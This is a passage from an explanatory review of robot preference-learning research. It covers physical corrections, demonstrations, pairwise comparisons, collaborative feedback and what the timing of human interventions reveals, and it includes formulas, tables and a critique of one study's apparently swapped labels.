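| Measure | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final weights and correct weights | No clear difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in distance from table | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
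| Final error in cup orientation | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates that moved a weight the wrong way | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Force and time spent pushing | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The one-at-a-time rule worked as intended. Participants accidentally taught the robot fewer wrong things, and when several features needed correcting, the robot ended up with better weights. With the all-at-once rule, the robot's weights temporarily became less accurate partway through the harder task, because people had taught it something wrong and then had to undo it.

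In the simpler task, however, the one-at-a-time rule did worse on the only feature people were trying to fix. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule updated the wrong weight. But the measure counts errors in both directions, so the robot may instead have ended up too close to the table.

The choice of rule made little difference to the person pushing during the task. In simulation, the person spent less time correcting the one-at-a-time robot, but with real people Losey and colleagues found no significant difference in pushing time or force, and no overall difference in the quality of the robot's actual motion. Better weights could still save effort in later tasks, but participants never got that benefit because the robot started every task in this experiment with a wrong objective.

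Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at learning what they meant (p = 0.031) and less likely to need a correction undone (p < 0.01), but they did not feel they had taught it the task more successfully. They were told which rule each robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings.

### Goals chosen by the experimenters

In both experiments, participants worked towards a goal the researchers had chosen. Losey and colleagues explain that they had no direct access to what each participant wanted from the robot, which might differ from person to person. They therefore specified the correct weights themselves and showed participants the resulting motion.

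Assigning every participant the same objective makes the results much easier to measure. The researchers can compare the robot's weights with the correct ones and calculate its regret, which they could not do if the correct weights existed only in the participant's head. Differences in force or time are also more likely to come from the robot than from some people having more demanding preferences, which is particularly useful when there are only ten or twelve participants.

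But an assigned objective also limits what the experiments can show. One of the survey statements was "By the end, the robot understood how I wanted it to do the task," but the researchers had just shown participants the motion they were meant to want. The high ratings are therefore good evidence that people can use pushes to communicate a goal they already know, but not that a robot can discover a preference nobody has stated.

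These experiments avoided several difficulties by design. Participants knew the robot was wrong and that they were supposed to step in, so they did not have to decide whether its behaviour bothered them enough to act. They had already seen a good motion, whereas someone at home may only find out what they like by watching the robot try things. The researchers also defined the goal using features the robot already had, so participants never had to teach it a preference it could not represent.

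Researchers outside this group use assigned objectives too. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), researchers told participants to train a Fetch robot to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people typed corrections to a simulated arm while looking at its current path and a goal path. The researchers chose each goal in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, to keep conditions the same for everyone. Participants rated the new method as better than two alternatives at understanding their intent, which in this study was the assigned goal.

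The method in that experiment uses a language model to work out which features a correction is about. The researchers acknowledge that the model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones". An experiment in which everyone has to protect a laptop from coffee cannot reveal this weakness, because almost anyone would want to do that. Experimenters often assign objectives like this because participants need to understand them quickly.

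### Testing without a known answer

If researchers instead let people pursue their own preferences, they have no correct answer to compare the robot's estimate with. Wang and Fitzgerald point out that nobody can observe a person's values directly, so they test whether the learned values can be used to identify the goal a person was aiming for and to predict corrections. This evidence is indirect, since a model could predict a person's corrections well and still be wrong about why they made them.

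*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) uses recorded choices instead. Nine healthy adults tried ankle and elbow exoskeletons, which are powered braces. With the ankle device, participants walked on a treadmill at three speeds and tried 101 patterns of assistance at each speed. They compared each pattern after the first with the one before it, and could call it a tie.

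Because the order of the patterns did not depend on the participants' answers, the researchers could test every learning method on the same recorded choices, without telling anyone what to prefer. But the participants never felt a device adapt to them, so the researchers cannot tell from the recordings how that would have changed their choices.

Other researchers ask people how they found teaching the robot. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, had people teach a JACO2 arm how to hand them objects. Some people want a quick handover and others a cautious one, and the researchers let participants choose. In an earlier study of the same kind, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants ranked three handover motions at a time and could save favourites.

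Dennler and colleagues argue that a robot can learn people's preferences accurately without people feeling that it is improving. A robot that shows only the most informative options may keep presenting mediocre motions even after it has a good estimate of what people like. Their method looks for options that are both easy to tell apart and increasingly good, and participants preferred it to the alternatives. Experiments with assigned objectives tend to focus on whether the final weights are right, so they could easily miss this problem.

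### What people choose when the choice is theirs

Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied people's own preferences in *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*. Participants demonstrated a household task to a robot arm, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. The robot then offered different ways of performing it, and participants used a graphical interface to find the one they liked.

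The options lay on a Pareto front, meaning that none could be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. For example, a smoother motion might follow the original demonstration less closely. The researchers first gave ten people a few options to check that these trade-offs made sense to users. They then let 20 people explore a wider range of options across several tasks.

Hertel and colleagues found that preferences differed between people and between tasks. For instance, people wanted a different degree of smoothness for placing a dish than for closing the dishwasher. The clearest general trend was that people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved in their own demonstrations.

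These results cast doubt on the idea that a robot can learn a person's weights once and use them for every task. If someone's preferred smoothness depends on the task, a weight learned while loading dishes could be wrong for closing the door. This is less of a problem in the mug example, where the robot uses what it has learned during the rest of the same task. The results also suggest that Losey and colleagues' participants would have chosen different motions if they had been allowed to choose.

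The difference between how people move and how they want a robot to move also matters when they correct it. Someone who pushes a robot arm jerkily probably doesn't want it to move jerkily afterwards. The study covered only short tasks with a single arm, and participants could express only the preferences that the interface offered.

### Where and how firmly a robot may touch someone

In all the mug examples, the person touches the robot to change how it carries something. In care work, the robot often has to touch the person, and the preference may be about the touch itself. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that reaches across someone in bed to wash their upper arm. The robot's arm may press on the person's torso and shoulder at the same time, and reducing the pressure in one place can increase it in the other.

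The researchers first surveyed 98 adults with an average age of 58, 49 of whom reported a disability. Participants saw a sketch of a soft, human-shaped helper robot and marked on a 37-region body map where they would be comfortable with it touching them. They did this for practical help, emergencies and sympathetic touch. They selected the arms and hands most often, and often selected the back for help that involved supporting their weight. Very few selected the buttocks or genitals.

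Madan and colleagues used these answers to set a starting limit on the force for each part of the body:

$$f^{\max}(b)=0.7\times f^{\text{pain}}(b)\times S(b)$$

Here $f^{\text{pain}}(b)$ is a pain limit for body part $b$ from earlier biomechanical research, and $S(b)$ is how often people selected that part, divided by how often they selected the most popular one. If a body part has a pain limit of 100 newtons and people selected it half as often as the most popular part, the robot's starting limit would be 35 newtons.

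The formula is cautious, but it uses people's answers about where they accept touch to estimate how firmly they want it. Someone might accept only a light touch on the arm, or might rarely want help with their back but need firm support when they do. The researchers warn that what people say they prefer can differ from what feels comfortable during real contact. They use the survey only as a starting point, and the robot adjusts its limits when the person reports discomfort.

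If someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", for instance, the robot slightly lowers its force limit for the abdomen and moves away. It then pauses to try different orders of priority in a simulation of itself and the person, such as protecting the abdomen before the shoulder or before following its planned path exactly. A lower-priority aim can affect the motion only in ways that don't interfere with a higher one. Once the robot finds an order that works, it continues the task. The pauses averaged 52 seconds at first and later about 30, but they spare the person from the robot's trial and error.

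In a separate test with 11 people, the researchers compared this kind of spoken description with asking for a specific change in newtons. Ten of the 11 preferred describing how they felt, and participants found it significantly less mentally demanding and less irritating. This fits Jin and colleagues' argument that people find it hard to get the size of a correction right, although Madan and colleagues still ask people to distinguish a small change from a large one.

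Finally, eight people without visible mobility limitations lay still while the robot wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Each tried the learning method and a simpler one that gave priority to whichever body part was furthest over its limit. Seven of the eight preferred the learning method. With so few people, this is only suggestive. If everyone had chosen at random, one method or the other would have received at least seven votes about 7% of the time.

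| Average rating out of 5 | Simpler method | Learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The ratings for safety and comfort were already close to the maximum with the simpler method, so learning could improve them only slightly. The ratings differed most on how well the robot cleaned, where even the learning method scored only about 3 out of 5. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people prefer a robot that learns their limits, but very little that they find it more comfortable.

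## What do demonstrations, comparisons and reactions reveal that corrections do not?

When someone corrects a robot, the robot learns mainly about motions close to the one it was making. A person who pushes the mug down by 10 centimetres hasn't shown the robot how fast to move or whether a completely different route would be better. People can give the robot this information by performing the task themselves or choosing between two of its motions. They also give some of it unintentionally while doing their part of a shared job.

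### Matching the totals of a demonstration

The best-known way to learn from demonstrations is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. The robot adds up each feature along each demonstration and averages the totals across demonstrations. It then looks for a probability distribution over trajectories with the same averages. Many distributions fit, so the robot picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would assume something the demonstrations do not show.

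To find this distribution, one maximises $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$ while holding the average totals fixed. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\log P(\xi)$ equal to $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$ plus a constant, so

$$P(\xi\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi')}}$$

This is the noisy-rational model with $\beta$ set to 1. The weights $\theta$ enter the derivation as the multipliers that hold the totals in place. To find them, the robot repeatedly moves the weights in the direction

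$$\bar\Phi_{\text{person}}-\sum_{\xi}P(\xi\mid\theta)\,\Phi(\xi)$$

which is the person's average totals minus the totals the model currently expects. The learning stops when the two sets of totals agree.

Suppose the mug can take only the high and low paths from the earlier example, and the person demonstrates the low path three times and the high path once. The model matches these totals when it gives the low path a probability of 75%, which requires the low path to score about 1.1 more than the high one. Weights of 1.57 on closeness and 0 on shortness achieve this, but so do weights of 2.14 and 1. The robot can't tell whether the person cares about short paths until it sees them work in a different scene. If the person demonstrates the low path all four times, no finite weights fit exactly, so the designer has to keep the weights from growing without limit.

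Summing over all trajectories is impractical for a robot arm. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) compare the demonstration only with the robot's own plan. They use the same update rule that Bajcsy and colleagues use for corrections, with the person's full demonstration in place of the intended trajectory. This also lets the robot learn about speed, which the method for corrections does not capture. However, the person has to perform the whole task at least once.

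### How the arm distorts a demonstration

When people demonstrate a task by moving the robot's arm, the motors usually cancel out its weight. Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, explain why guiding the arm is still hard. The arm keeps its inertia, so the person has to do all the work of starting and turning it. A seven-jointed arm also has one more joint than it needs to position and orient its hand, so the elbow can swing while the hand stays still, and the person has to manage both. Collecting demonstrations can take several hours, and the demonstrations become worse and less consistent as people tire.

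If someone wants a quick motion but finds the arm too sluggish to move quickly, the recorded trajectory will be slow, and a robot that matches its feature totals will wrongly infer that the person prefers slow motion. Averaging several demonstrations does not help, because the arm is equally sluggish in all of them.

Tuma and colleagues reduce the problem by using the motors to help the person move the arm. Their robot estimates the force of the person's hand from sensors in its joints, filters out changes too fast to be deliberate, and accelerates the arm in the direction of the push. It also damps the spare motion of the elbow. In a study with 16 participants, the assistance significantly reduced physical effort, and people clearly preferred it. KUKA, which makes the arm, funded the study. The main part of the assistance ignores vertical forces, because it would otherwise amplify small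 errors in cancelling the arm's weight. Lowering a mug might therefore remain harder than moving it sideways, which would introduce a new distortion.

Avaei and colleagues instead simplify the demonstration. People can show the path first without worrying about timing, then show the speed while the arm moves freely only along a straight line. The robot also learns only from the position of its hand, so people do not have to place its elbow correctly.

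In a test with 14 people, participants taught a robot arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. They chose their own preferences, unlike in the experiments by Losey and colleagues. Most wanted a constant, medium speed, but some wanted the robot to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up there. Participants guided the robot for an average of 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied, and most needed no further demonstrations when the start, goal or obstacle moved. One participant had to give feedback three times in the first scene because the robot could not capture an exact height preference.

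In a second experiment, the researchers assigned three path preferences and compared the robot's path with the participants' own demonstrations. The robot's path differed from the demonstrations by an average of 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal, depending on the scene. Paths that deliberately violated one of the preferences differed by 23% to 39%. Participants rated the robot's path clearly higher than these, so moderate errors in shape seem to matter little to people if the robot respects what they asked for. However, the study did not test a competing learning method, so it does not show how much of this success came from separating path and speed.

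### What people do and what they want

Even a perfect demonstration may not show what a person wants from a robot, as early research on self-driving cars suggested. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested engineers' common assumption that a car should learn its owner's driving style. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

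Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also preferred the style they believed was theirs, but they were often wrong about which one that was. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their real one.

The experiment was small, and the simulator did not move, which may have affected how fast the driving felt. The difference between actual and preferred style was significant in only two of the four driving tasks, and in another the average student preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own. But later studies had similar results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people in a much more realistic simulator rated a replay of their own driving significantly lower than a generic, passive style. *MAVERIC* (2023)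 cites evidence that even aggressive drivers prefer to ride in a defensive car, perhaps more strongly than others do. A survey of 352 people, described in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *what driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars*, also suggests that people want a less aggressive version of human driving. The survey is weaker evidence because it relied on people's descriptions of how they drive, and Basu and colleagues found that people are poor judges of their own driving style.

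Riding in a car is different from working beside a robot arm, but Hertel and colleagues found a similar gap between behaviour and preference when people wanted an arm to move much more smoothly than they had moved it themselves. Maximum-entropy inference is badly suited to such cases because it is designed to reproduce the demonstration's feature totals. With enough data, it will copy an aggressive driver's style very accurately. More demonstrations reduce the effect of random slips, but if what people do consistently differs from what they want, more demonstrations only make the robot more confident in the wrong preferences.

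*MAVERIC* proposes learning the person's driving style and then making the car drive more or less aggressively than they do. This still leaves the question of how much to adjust. Basu and colleagues conclude that cars need other kinds of input from their users, such as judgements people make as passengers.

### Choosing between two motions

In a comparison, the person judges the robot's behaviour without having to perform anything. With only two options, the noisy-rational formula becomes

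$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)}+e^{R(\xi_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\xi_1)-R(\xi_2))}}$$

where $\xi_1\succ\xi_2$ means that the person picks the first motion. Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model. The robot can compute it exactly, since it knows both options.

But a single comparison provides very little information. If a robot is considering eight equally likely objectives, it needs at least three comparisons to single one out, and usually more because people's answers are noisy. An answer also doesn't show how strong the preference was or whether the chosen motion was any good. For example, a person might choose a motion that spills half the coffee over one that spills all of it, but find neither acceptable.

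A robot can therefore save the person time by choosing its questions carefully. Mehta and Losey train several reward models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. For each pair of motions, the robot calculates the expected information gain:

$$I=H\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\Big)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}H(p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability, according to model $j$, that the person will pick the first motion, and $m$ is the number of models. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the answer in bits, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew which model was right. With two models, three possible pairs might look like this:

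| Pair | Model 1's probability for the first motion | Model 2's probability for the first motion | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug low or mug upside down | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Two nearly identical paths | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Low and long or high and short | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

A robot that asked only about what it was least sure of might pick the second pair, where the person wouldn't know the answer either. The formula gives higher scores to questions that the person should find easy but for which the models predict different answers.

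Mehta and Losey tested this with 500 simulated people, each of whom gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. The robot performed significantly better when it chose informative questions than when it picked questions at random. But the simulated people answered noisily according to a fixed reward, and real people may be less consistent. They may also dislike being asked only informative questions, since Dennler and colleagues found that a robot can learn well from such questions without seeming to improve.

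### Comparisons in people's own words

It can be hard to say which of two motions is better overall when each is better in a different way. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one video it picks up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Their method lets people name the aspects that matter to them, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better video on each.

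A single reward model takes the person's words as an input. For an aspect $l$, the probability that the person prefers the first motion is

$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2\mid l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\xi_1\mid l)-r(\xi_2\mid l))}}$$

Since the model builds on one already trained on language, it does not need separate training for "fast" and "efficient". The robot then learns to act according to a target score for each aspect, so users can later adjust its behaviour by changing the targets.

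Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks. The table compares it with learning from overall comparisons and with copying successful attempts. People who gave overall comparisons judged many more pairs, to make up for giving only one answer per pair.

| Task | Success with separate aspects | Success with overall comparisons | Success when copying | Who named the aspects |
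|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% | Researchers |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% | The people comparing |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% | Researchers |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% | Researchers |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% | |

The improvement is large, but only the toast task tested people's own words. The other three tasks instead show the benefit of asking several specific questions. The cube task's design also favours the method, because it tests whether a robot can switch between bowls on request.

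In the toast task, people used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of videos, so a fixed questionnaire would probably have missed some of what they noticed. Because people watched each pair once and answered several questions about it, each judgement was faster, by a factor of about 1.85 in Torne and colleagues' measurements. At five judgements per pair, roughly the average for the toast task, each pair would still take about 2.7 times as long as a single overall comparison.

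Separate judgements also don't show how a person trades one quality against another. If one motion is faster and the other is more careful, the person's overall choice is evidence of how they weigh speed against care, which separate answers about speed and care don't provide. With this method, someone still has to decide on the trade-off when setting the target scores.

### Learning while the person works

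Demonstrations and comparisons require people to stop what they are doing and teach. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what a robot can learn while working with a person. In the experiment, a robot arm passed ingredients to a participant assembling a pizza. The robot knew which ingredients the pizza needed, but not the order the participant wanted them in or how many they wanted on the table at once.

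Participants could press one of two buttons to mark the robot's last action as acceptable or unacceptable, and the robot learned from this feedback. It also learned from the participants' own actions, treating each one as a choice among everything they could have done at that moment. If someone has both cheese and sauce in front of them and adds the cheese first, the robot infers that it should bring the cheese first next time.

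Candon and colleagues use the same formula for both:

$$P(\text{accepted actions})=\frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{accepted}}e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{all}}e^{\beta R(a)}}$$

The "acceptable" button gives the robot more information than the "unacceptable" button. Suppose the robot could have brought any of four ingredients. If the participant presses "acceptable", the robot infers that its choice was better than the other three. If they press "unacceptable", it infers only that at least one of the other three would have been better.

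In simulation, combining both sources worked clearly better than using either alone. After ten pizzas, the average error in the robot's weights was 0.15, compared with 0.25 for button presses and 0.24 for the person's own actions. The results with 21 real participants, who each made three pizzas, were less clear:

| What the robot learned from | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the preference |
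|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 1.005 | 47% |
| The person's own actions | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The differences in the weights were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Adding button presses to people's own actions did not visibly improve the robot's behaviour. One likely reason is that the simulated people gave correct feedback after every robot action, while the real participants pressed a button only when they chose to, even though a second, talking robot sometimes reminded them.

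Participants picked their preference from a list and practised it first, so they may have followed it more strictly than they would at home. The researchers also ran the learning afterwards on recorded data, so no participant experienced a robot that was adapting to them.

The method assumes that the same set of weights governs both what people do and what they want the robot to do. This is reasonable for the order of pizza toppings, since a person who adds cheese first needs the cheese first. It would be a poor assumption for smoothness or speed, because people often want a robot to move differently from how they move themselves. The robot's actions also limit what it can learn. If it has brought only the sauce, a person who adds the sauce has shown very little about the order they like.

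### Combining the inputs

Mehta and Losey designed a method that learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together. It relies on one idea: whatever the person did was better than similar things they could have done instead. For a demonstration $\xi$, the robot generates alternatives by bending it at random,

$$\tilde\xi=\xi+M\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is random noise and the matrix $M$ smooths it along the path, as in the method for corrections. The robot then trains a neural network to score the demonstration above these alternatives. It treats a correction in the same way, but also scores the corrected segment above the one the robot had planned. It uses comparisons exactly as the person gave them and adds no random alternatives, because the motion the person picked might be only the better of two bad ones.

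Every input therefore becomes a set of pairs, each with a better and a worse motion, and the network minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\frac{e^{R_\theta(\text{better})}}{e^{R_\theta(\text{better})}+e^{R_\theta(\text{worse})}}$$

The robot trains three networks to score trajectories, each from a different random starting point, and looks for the trajectory with the highest combined score. Comparing a demonstration with one alternative at a time avoids summing over every possible trajectory, which maximum-entropy inference requires. But the robot also treats flaws in the demonstration as preferences. If a heavy arm made someone's hand drift 3 centimetres too high, the path they wanted may be among the alternatives that the robot learns to score lower.

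In simulations with six inputs in total, two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons worked significantly better than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. When all six inputs were of one kind, corrections worked best. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot updating its reward between corrections, so that each correction could fix what was still wrong, whereas all the demonstrations came before any learning.

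In a study that followed, 15 people each taught a robot arm one of three assigned tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Everyone tried the unified method and three others, giving each method six inputs. Two of the others learned from demonstrations, one by copying the person's actions and one by inferring a reward. The third learned from two demonstrations and four comparisons.

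The unified method came closest to the ideal motion on average. When the task was to keep away from the person, it did significantly better than all three alternatives. In the other two tasks, it significantly outperformed both reward-learning methods but not the method that copied actions. Participants rated it the best learner, but they found it no easier to give feedback to than the others and did not clearly like using several kinds of input. They also did not significantly prefer it to the copying method for future use.

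These results are tentative because each task had only five participants. The reward-learning methods also took over 15 minutes in total, compared with about 10 for the other two, which may have influenced people's ratings. Each method received a different mix of inputs, so the study with people could not separate the benefit of the mix from the benefit of the learning method, although the simulation did.

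### Which input to use

The best input depends on what the robot is missing and what the person can comfortably do.

| Input | Works best when | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The task is new, or the robot doesn't know the goal or speed | Moving the arm through the whole task |
| Correction | Most of the motion is already good | A short push, but they have to watch the robot and be within reach |
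| Comparison | People can judge a motion but cannot perform it well | Watching two motions for each answer |
| Button press | The robot acts in distinct steps | Repeated small interruptions |
| The person's own work | The same preference applies to both partners | No extra effort |

The way people give a demonstration matters too. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares guiding an arm by hand with using a joystick or hand gestures. Guiding by hand was more efficient when the tool had to be aligned precisely, but the other two methods were competitive for simply picking up an object from above. Gestures let people teach a robot they cannot safely touch, although errors in tracking the hand made some demonstrations noisy. Wrapping a cable was difficult with all three methods, partly because people had to plan the robot's whole motion in advance.

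When people can give several kinds of input, Mehta and Losey have them start with demonstrations and leave comparisons until last. They cite an earlier proof that a robot should collect volunteered information before asking questions. A rough idea of the task lets the robot avoid asking about motions that nobody would want.

A second kind of input can also expose errors in the first. Mehta and Losey describe a person who cannot reach the far side of a table, so all their demonstrations stop short of the goal. The same person could easily choose between two motions that do reach it. A robot might use such disagreements between inputs to work out which to trust, but Mehta and Losey leave this to future work.

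## When do people step in, and what does the timing reveal?

Someone who works beside a robot every day has to decide whether its behaviour warrants a push, which the participants in Losey and colleagues' experiments did not have to do. If a person lets the robot carry a mug halfway across the table and then grabs its arm, the first half of the movement was probably acceptable and something in the last few seconds probably was not. To learn from such timing, a robot needs a realistic model of when people step in.

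Much of what researchers know about when people step in, and what the timing reveals, comes from one group at Yale University. The group first ran an experiment with 60 people to see what makes them intervene. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) then used data from the same set-up to test what a robot could learn from the timing.

### Supervising a good robot and a poor one

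Each participant spent about an hour supervising a seven-joint Kinova arm as it put blocks into holes. The blocks came in four shapes, and each shape had four holes of different colours. The robot made 64 attempts per person, and the researchers set it to succeed in 75% of them for half the participants and 25% for the other half. When it failed, it aimed slightly off the hole or at a hole of the wrong colour. Participants could grab the arm at any time, and when they let go, the robot headed for the nearest suitable goal.

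The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus based on its successes. In fact, the robot followed a fixed script, and everyone received the full bonus. The script kept the robot's performance the same for everyone in a group. But people with the poor robot corrected it dozens of times without seeing it improve, which may have changed how they treated it.

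The robot also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion takes the efficient route that most people would expect. Legible motion lets an observer tell early where the robot is going, for example by swinging wide of the other holes, and illegible motion leaves this unclear. A standard formula gives the probability an observer should assign to a goal $g$ after seeing part of the path:

$$P(g\mid \text{path so far})\propto\frac{e^{-C(\text{path so far})-C(\text{shortest way on to }g)}}{e^{-C(\text{shortest path from start to }g)}}$$

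Here $C$ is length, so the formula penalises detours. Suppose a red hole and a blue hole are both 40 centimetres from the start. After moving 20 centimetres, the arm is 20 centimetres from the red hole and 30 from the blue one. This is no detour on the way to the red hole, but a 10-centimetre detour on the way to the blue one. With lengths in units of 10 centimetres, the observer should assign red a probability of 73%. A motion is more legible if the probability of the true goal is high early on.

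With two success rates and three kinds of motion, there were six groups of ten people. The researchers expected people to rely on the good robot. They predicted that people would correct it later and miss more of its failures, and that the poor robot would attract more unneeded corrections. They reported the reverse of all three predictions:

| Measure | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
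| Sound trials that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Time before the correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time before the correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Path still to go at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path still to go at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

The researchers found no clear difference in timing when the motion was illegible. Legibility also had no clear effect on how well people told failures from successes.

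The researchers suggest that people expect a lot from a good robot and step in at the first sign of a mistake, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. As evidence, they report that the good robot's motion had, on average, diverged less from the correct goal when people stepped in. But this average includes unneeded corrections, made when the robot was already heading for the right hole. The divergence in those cases is small whatever the person's standards are. Since people made more unneeded corrections to the good robot, its average would be lower even if they judged its real mistakes no more strictly.

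The researchers also treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent in the timing analysis, which they acknowledge may exaggerate their certainty. The rates of missed and unneeded corrections avoid this problem because they use one figure per person, but these figures varied widely. Unneeded corrections to the good robot averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a few very active participants probably account for much of the average.

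### Does silence mean approval?

People leave a robot alone far more often than they push it, but some uncorrected trials still fail. The researchers report that 4.1% of uncorrected trials with the poor robot were failures, compared with 7.1% with the good robot (p = 0.022). They therefore advise designers to be more wary of treating a lack of correction as approval when the robot is good.

These percentages do not fit the rates in the table above. In 100 trials, the poor robot fails 75 times. If people miss 11.3% of those failures, about 8.5 go uncorrected. People also leave 98% of the 25 successes uncorrected, which is 24.5 trials. That makes 33 uncorrected trials, of which 26% are failures. The good robot fails 25 times in 100 trials. People miss 0.7 of those failures and leave 67.6 of the 75 successes uncorrected, so only about 1% of its uncorrected trials are failures.

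Averaging over participants instead of pooling trials, as the researchers did, cannot explain the gap. Given how much participants varied in the failures they missed, the average for the poor robot must be at least about 20%.

The appendix suggests a likely cause. It repeats the analysis without the earliest trials, to allow for people getting used to the robot. The next table compares the reported percentages with what the other rates imply, first with the labels as printed and then with the two robots' labels swapped. The calculation assumes that the mix of successes and failures stayed the same throughout.

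| Trials counted | Robot, as labelled | Missed corrections | Failures among uncorrected trials, as reported | Implied by the label | Implied if the robots are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | Poor | 11.3% | 4.1% | 26% | 4.0% |
| All 64 | Good | 2.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| Last 56 | Poor | 8.6% | 3.1% | 21% | 3.0% |
| Last 56 | Good | 1.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Last 32 | Poor | 8.2% | 3.1% | 20% | 2.9% |
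| Last 32 | Good | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

With the robots swapped, the calculation comes close to the reported figure in every row. The correction counts also fit the swapped missed-correction rates better than the printed ones. The appendix reports 1,411 corrections to the poor robot, while the printed rates would give about 1,287 and the swapped rates 1,409. For the good robot, it reports 539, while the printed rates would give 608 and the swapped rates 568.

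The researchers therefore probably swapped the two robots' labels when they reported missed corrections and failures among uncorrected trials. The labels on unneeded corrections seem to be right. The good robot had only 480 failures, so at least 59 of its 539 corrections were unneeded. That is 4% of its sound trials, twice the 2.0% that swapping these labels would give it. It remains puzzling that the researchers found no significant difference between the robots in the share of corrections that were unneeded, since the rates imply less than 1% for the poor robot and about a quarter for the good one.

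If the labels were swapped, people missed about 11% of the good robot's failures and 3% of the poor robot's, as the researchers had originally predicted. People would then have judged the good robot less accurately, missing more of its failures and also correcting more of the trials that needed no correction. Holding it to a higher standard would not easily explain both errors. People may miss failures more easily when they are rare.

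The advice about silence is the wrong way round for the experiment as a whole under either reading. Silence was less reliable with the poor robot, by 26% to 1% with the printed labels and by about 8% to 4% with the swapped ones. With the swapped labels, the difference had roughly disappeared by the second half of the session. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of failure after silence}=\text{odds of failure before}\times\frac{\text{share of failures missed}}{\text{share of successes left alone}}$$

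The odds of failure start at 3 to 1 for the poor robot and 1 to 3 for the good one, a ninefold difference. Even a supervisor who is four times better at catching the poor robot's failures does not quite make up for this. To learn from silence, a robot must therefore account for both how often it fails and how attentive its supervisor is.

The researchers also suggest that a good robot might occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose, so that people make fewer unneeded corrections. But this would make it harder for the robot to learn, because the more often it fails, the less it can conclude from being left alone.

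Not intervening was probably stronger evidence of approval in this experiment than it would be in a home kitchen. Participants were watching every trial, could reach the arm, and believed they would be paid more if the robot succeeded. They also knew exactly what counted as success, because the experimenters had assigned the objective. Someone at home might leave a robot alone because they are busy cooking, or because it isn't worth getting up to correct a mug carried slightly too high.

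### Do people push harder to be more precise?

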